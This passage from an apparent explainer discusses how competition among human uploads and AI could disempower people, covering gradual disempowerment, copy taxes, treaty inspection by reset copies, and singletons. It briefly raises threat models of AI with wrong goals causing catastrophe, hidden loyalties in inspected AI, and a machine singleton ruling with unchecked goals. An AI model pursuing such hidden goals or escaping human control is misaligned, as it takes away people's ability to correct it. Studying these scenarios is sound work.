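Competition might also push people to merge their minds, leaving them less distinct as individuals. Sotala and Valpola propose connecting two brains through something like the 200 to 250 million fibres that join the halves of a human brain, possibly with an artificial extension of the cortex in between. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a link between their fields that neither could see alone. Merging could also solve problems of trust, because each mind could see for itself whether the other was committed to their shared goal.

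Uploads would have plenty of reasons to refuse to merge. Two communists might merge and discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a subtly flawed mind and send it to join a rival group. And nobody yet knows how to combine what two brains have learned, as with the copies who studied chemistry and law. But if merging became possible and profitable, uploads who didn't mind losing their separate identities would spread and displace those who did.

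Sotala and Valpola imagine an extreme case in which minds share nearly all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals. It might then make more sense to count the resources devoted to each goal than those each person controls. Half the world could be run in pursuit of a goal that came from a human, with no human, and perhaps no identifiable person, left to reconsider it.

### When institutions no longer need people

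Uploads would probably compete with AI long before they competed seriously with one another, because AI is much cheaper to run. So selection may matter first among the firms and governments that decide whom to employ.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People have some deliberate influence through voting and shopping, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers to carry out orders, which soldiers might refuse to do. States that can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

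If AI did the work, this pressure would weaken, even if no AI system sought power. Competition would push firms and countries to leave people out of decisions. Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

This problem would remain even if institutions employed uploads and so still needed human minds, because an employer would need the skills in a saved file rather than anyone's continued cooperation. If an upload went on strike, the employer could restart her from a copy saved before she decided to strike. Biological workers have to eat, rest and raise the next generation, so an economy that relies on them has to keep farms and schools running, whereas uploads need chips and electricity. An army made of copies of one obedient person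 would also lack soldiers with differing consciences, who might otherwise slow it down.

Copies could also have far more bargaining power than ordinary workers. If ten million copies of one lawyer do most of a country's legal work, and one of them decides that the terms are unbearable, the others will probably agree. They would form a very powerful union if they owned their backups and hardware, but would have almost no power if their employer did. Unenhanced people gain little in either case, because an economy that runs on uploads needs their labour no more than one that runs on AI.

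*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of several critiques of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence, but not that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI did what they wanted, the heads of the leading states and companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control, then agree among themselves to prevent it. On this view, a few people would likely end up with extreme power. The critique estimates that everyone losing power despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions why handing decisions to a trustworthy and more competent AI would be bad.

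A commenter defending the paper replies that legally owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Britain collects its taxes in the name of the King, who has no real say over them. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose power gradually and without noticing. Charles I and Louis XVI fought to keep it and were executed, and later kings gave way peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

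The example of the kings supports the critics on how power changes hands, but it also shows that legal ownership can outlast real control by centuries. The argument about owners is weaker still if the owners are themselves uploads, because selection then applies to them too. Those who reinvest everything will end up with most of the wealth, so ownership may stay with humans, but with a completely different kind of human.

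Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People also organise, resist and change their minds, and the expectation of powerful AI may cause major conflict before the AI arrives. The criticism is fair for scenarios that unfold over decades in full view, but resistance is much harder to organise when the change is invisible for its first 250 cycles and the uploads live through it many times faster than voters do.

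Matthew Barnett, responding to a forum post by Kulveit, questions whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power would be bad. His example is the industrial revolution, which reduced the influence of the aristocracy and which few people regret. But the aristocrats did lose control, so the example is a reason to accept that loss rather than to expect that humans would avoid it.

### Limits on copying

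Carlsmith separates two problems that call for different remedies. In the first, everybody dislikes the race. All the uploads might prefer to take their evenings off if the others did too, so an agreement could benefit them all. In the second, some competitors are like locusts and just want to spread as fast as possible. They have nothing to gain from slowing down, so someone has to stop them. A commenter replying to Carlsmith guesses that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by about 20%, and thinks people would need serious countermeasures if attackers had the advantage in space.

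The simplest remedy is to require a licence for copying, or to tax it. For the uploads who never take an evening off, a tax that reduced their copies by 1% in each cycle would cancel their advantage almost exactly. Bostrom prefers taxes to bans for outsourced minds, because a tax on modules and a subsidy for whole minds would still let people use modules where they help most. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves without limit, but screening them out at the start wouldn't be enough, because others might come to want the same thing through ordinary growth or enhancement.

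Inspectors should find an illegal upload easily while running one takes 20,000 chips, but they will struggle if an upload ever fits on a desktop computer. Until then, whoever sets the quota on copies and employs the inspectors is in control. That could be the voters, as long as copies can't outvote everyone else and raise the quota.

But a national limit applies only within that nation. If a country slows its uploads by 1% per cycle and its neighbour doesn't, the table applies to the two countries instead. Bostrom expects governments to anticipate this and give up their limits before any rival has overtaken them.

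### Treaties among uploads

Countries could agree on the same limits, and Shulman suggests how governments staffed by superorganisms might enforce such a treaty. Each country contributes copies of its people to joint inspection teams, which run inside a sealed program whose code anyone can read. The teams can go everywhere, and any member can raise the alarm. Members may send only short public messages, which leave no room for secret codes. The program regularly resets members to an earlier state, so they can't take military secrets home.

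Resetting uploaded inspectors limits what they can leak, which is a real advantage because no human inspector could credibly promise to forget everything. But resetting them doesn't show that they were honest to begin with, so each side must first make sure that the other's inspectors aren't hiding a flaw or a secret loyalty. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same difficulty with AI systems. A country won't let a foreign AI examine its own AI closely until it has checked the foreign one, and the other country has the same reason to refuse that check.

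If the treaty worked, control would belong to the groups of copies that signed it. Unenhanced voters would have a share only if their government still answered to them, and they couldn't easily check the inspectors' work. A treaty that ended the race between superorganisms might therefore make their joint rule over everyone else more secure.

### One power at the top

Bostrom concludes that if competition leads to one of these futures, only a singleton can prevent it permanently. A singleton is a single decision-making body at the highest level in the world, able to prevent threats to its own rule. Because it would have no rivals, it could let people take time off without falling behind. It would also have to control selection within its borders. Otherwise, its officials and police could end up being whichever minds were best at multiplying within a bureaucracy.

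A singleton could enforce a few basic laws and leave everything else alone. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of powers, and a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, since many copies with the same stable values could staff it.

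Who would be in control depends on the kind of singleton. A democratic world government could leave control with ordinary voters, if they could still understand and remove the people running it. In a superorganism, the founder whose saved state was copied to fill the offices would be in control. A machine would pursue the goals its makers gave it, whether or not any human still agreed with them. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent. Today a bad government may fall to its rivals or lose its citizens to better-run countries, but a singleton would have no rivals, and its citizens would have no other country to move to.

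It also matters when the uploads create a singleton. If they wait 1,000 cycles, the fast copiers, who never take an evening off, would be 95% of the population, and the singleton would probably protect their values. After 250 cycles, the other uploads would still be almost 99% of the population and could easily outvote the fast copiers, but they would have to create a world government to deal with a group that had grown from 0.1% of the population to 1.2%. Shulman recommends choosing, testing and training the earliest uploads very carefully, so that whatever they build later stays closer to human values.
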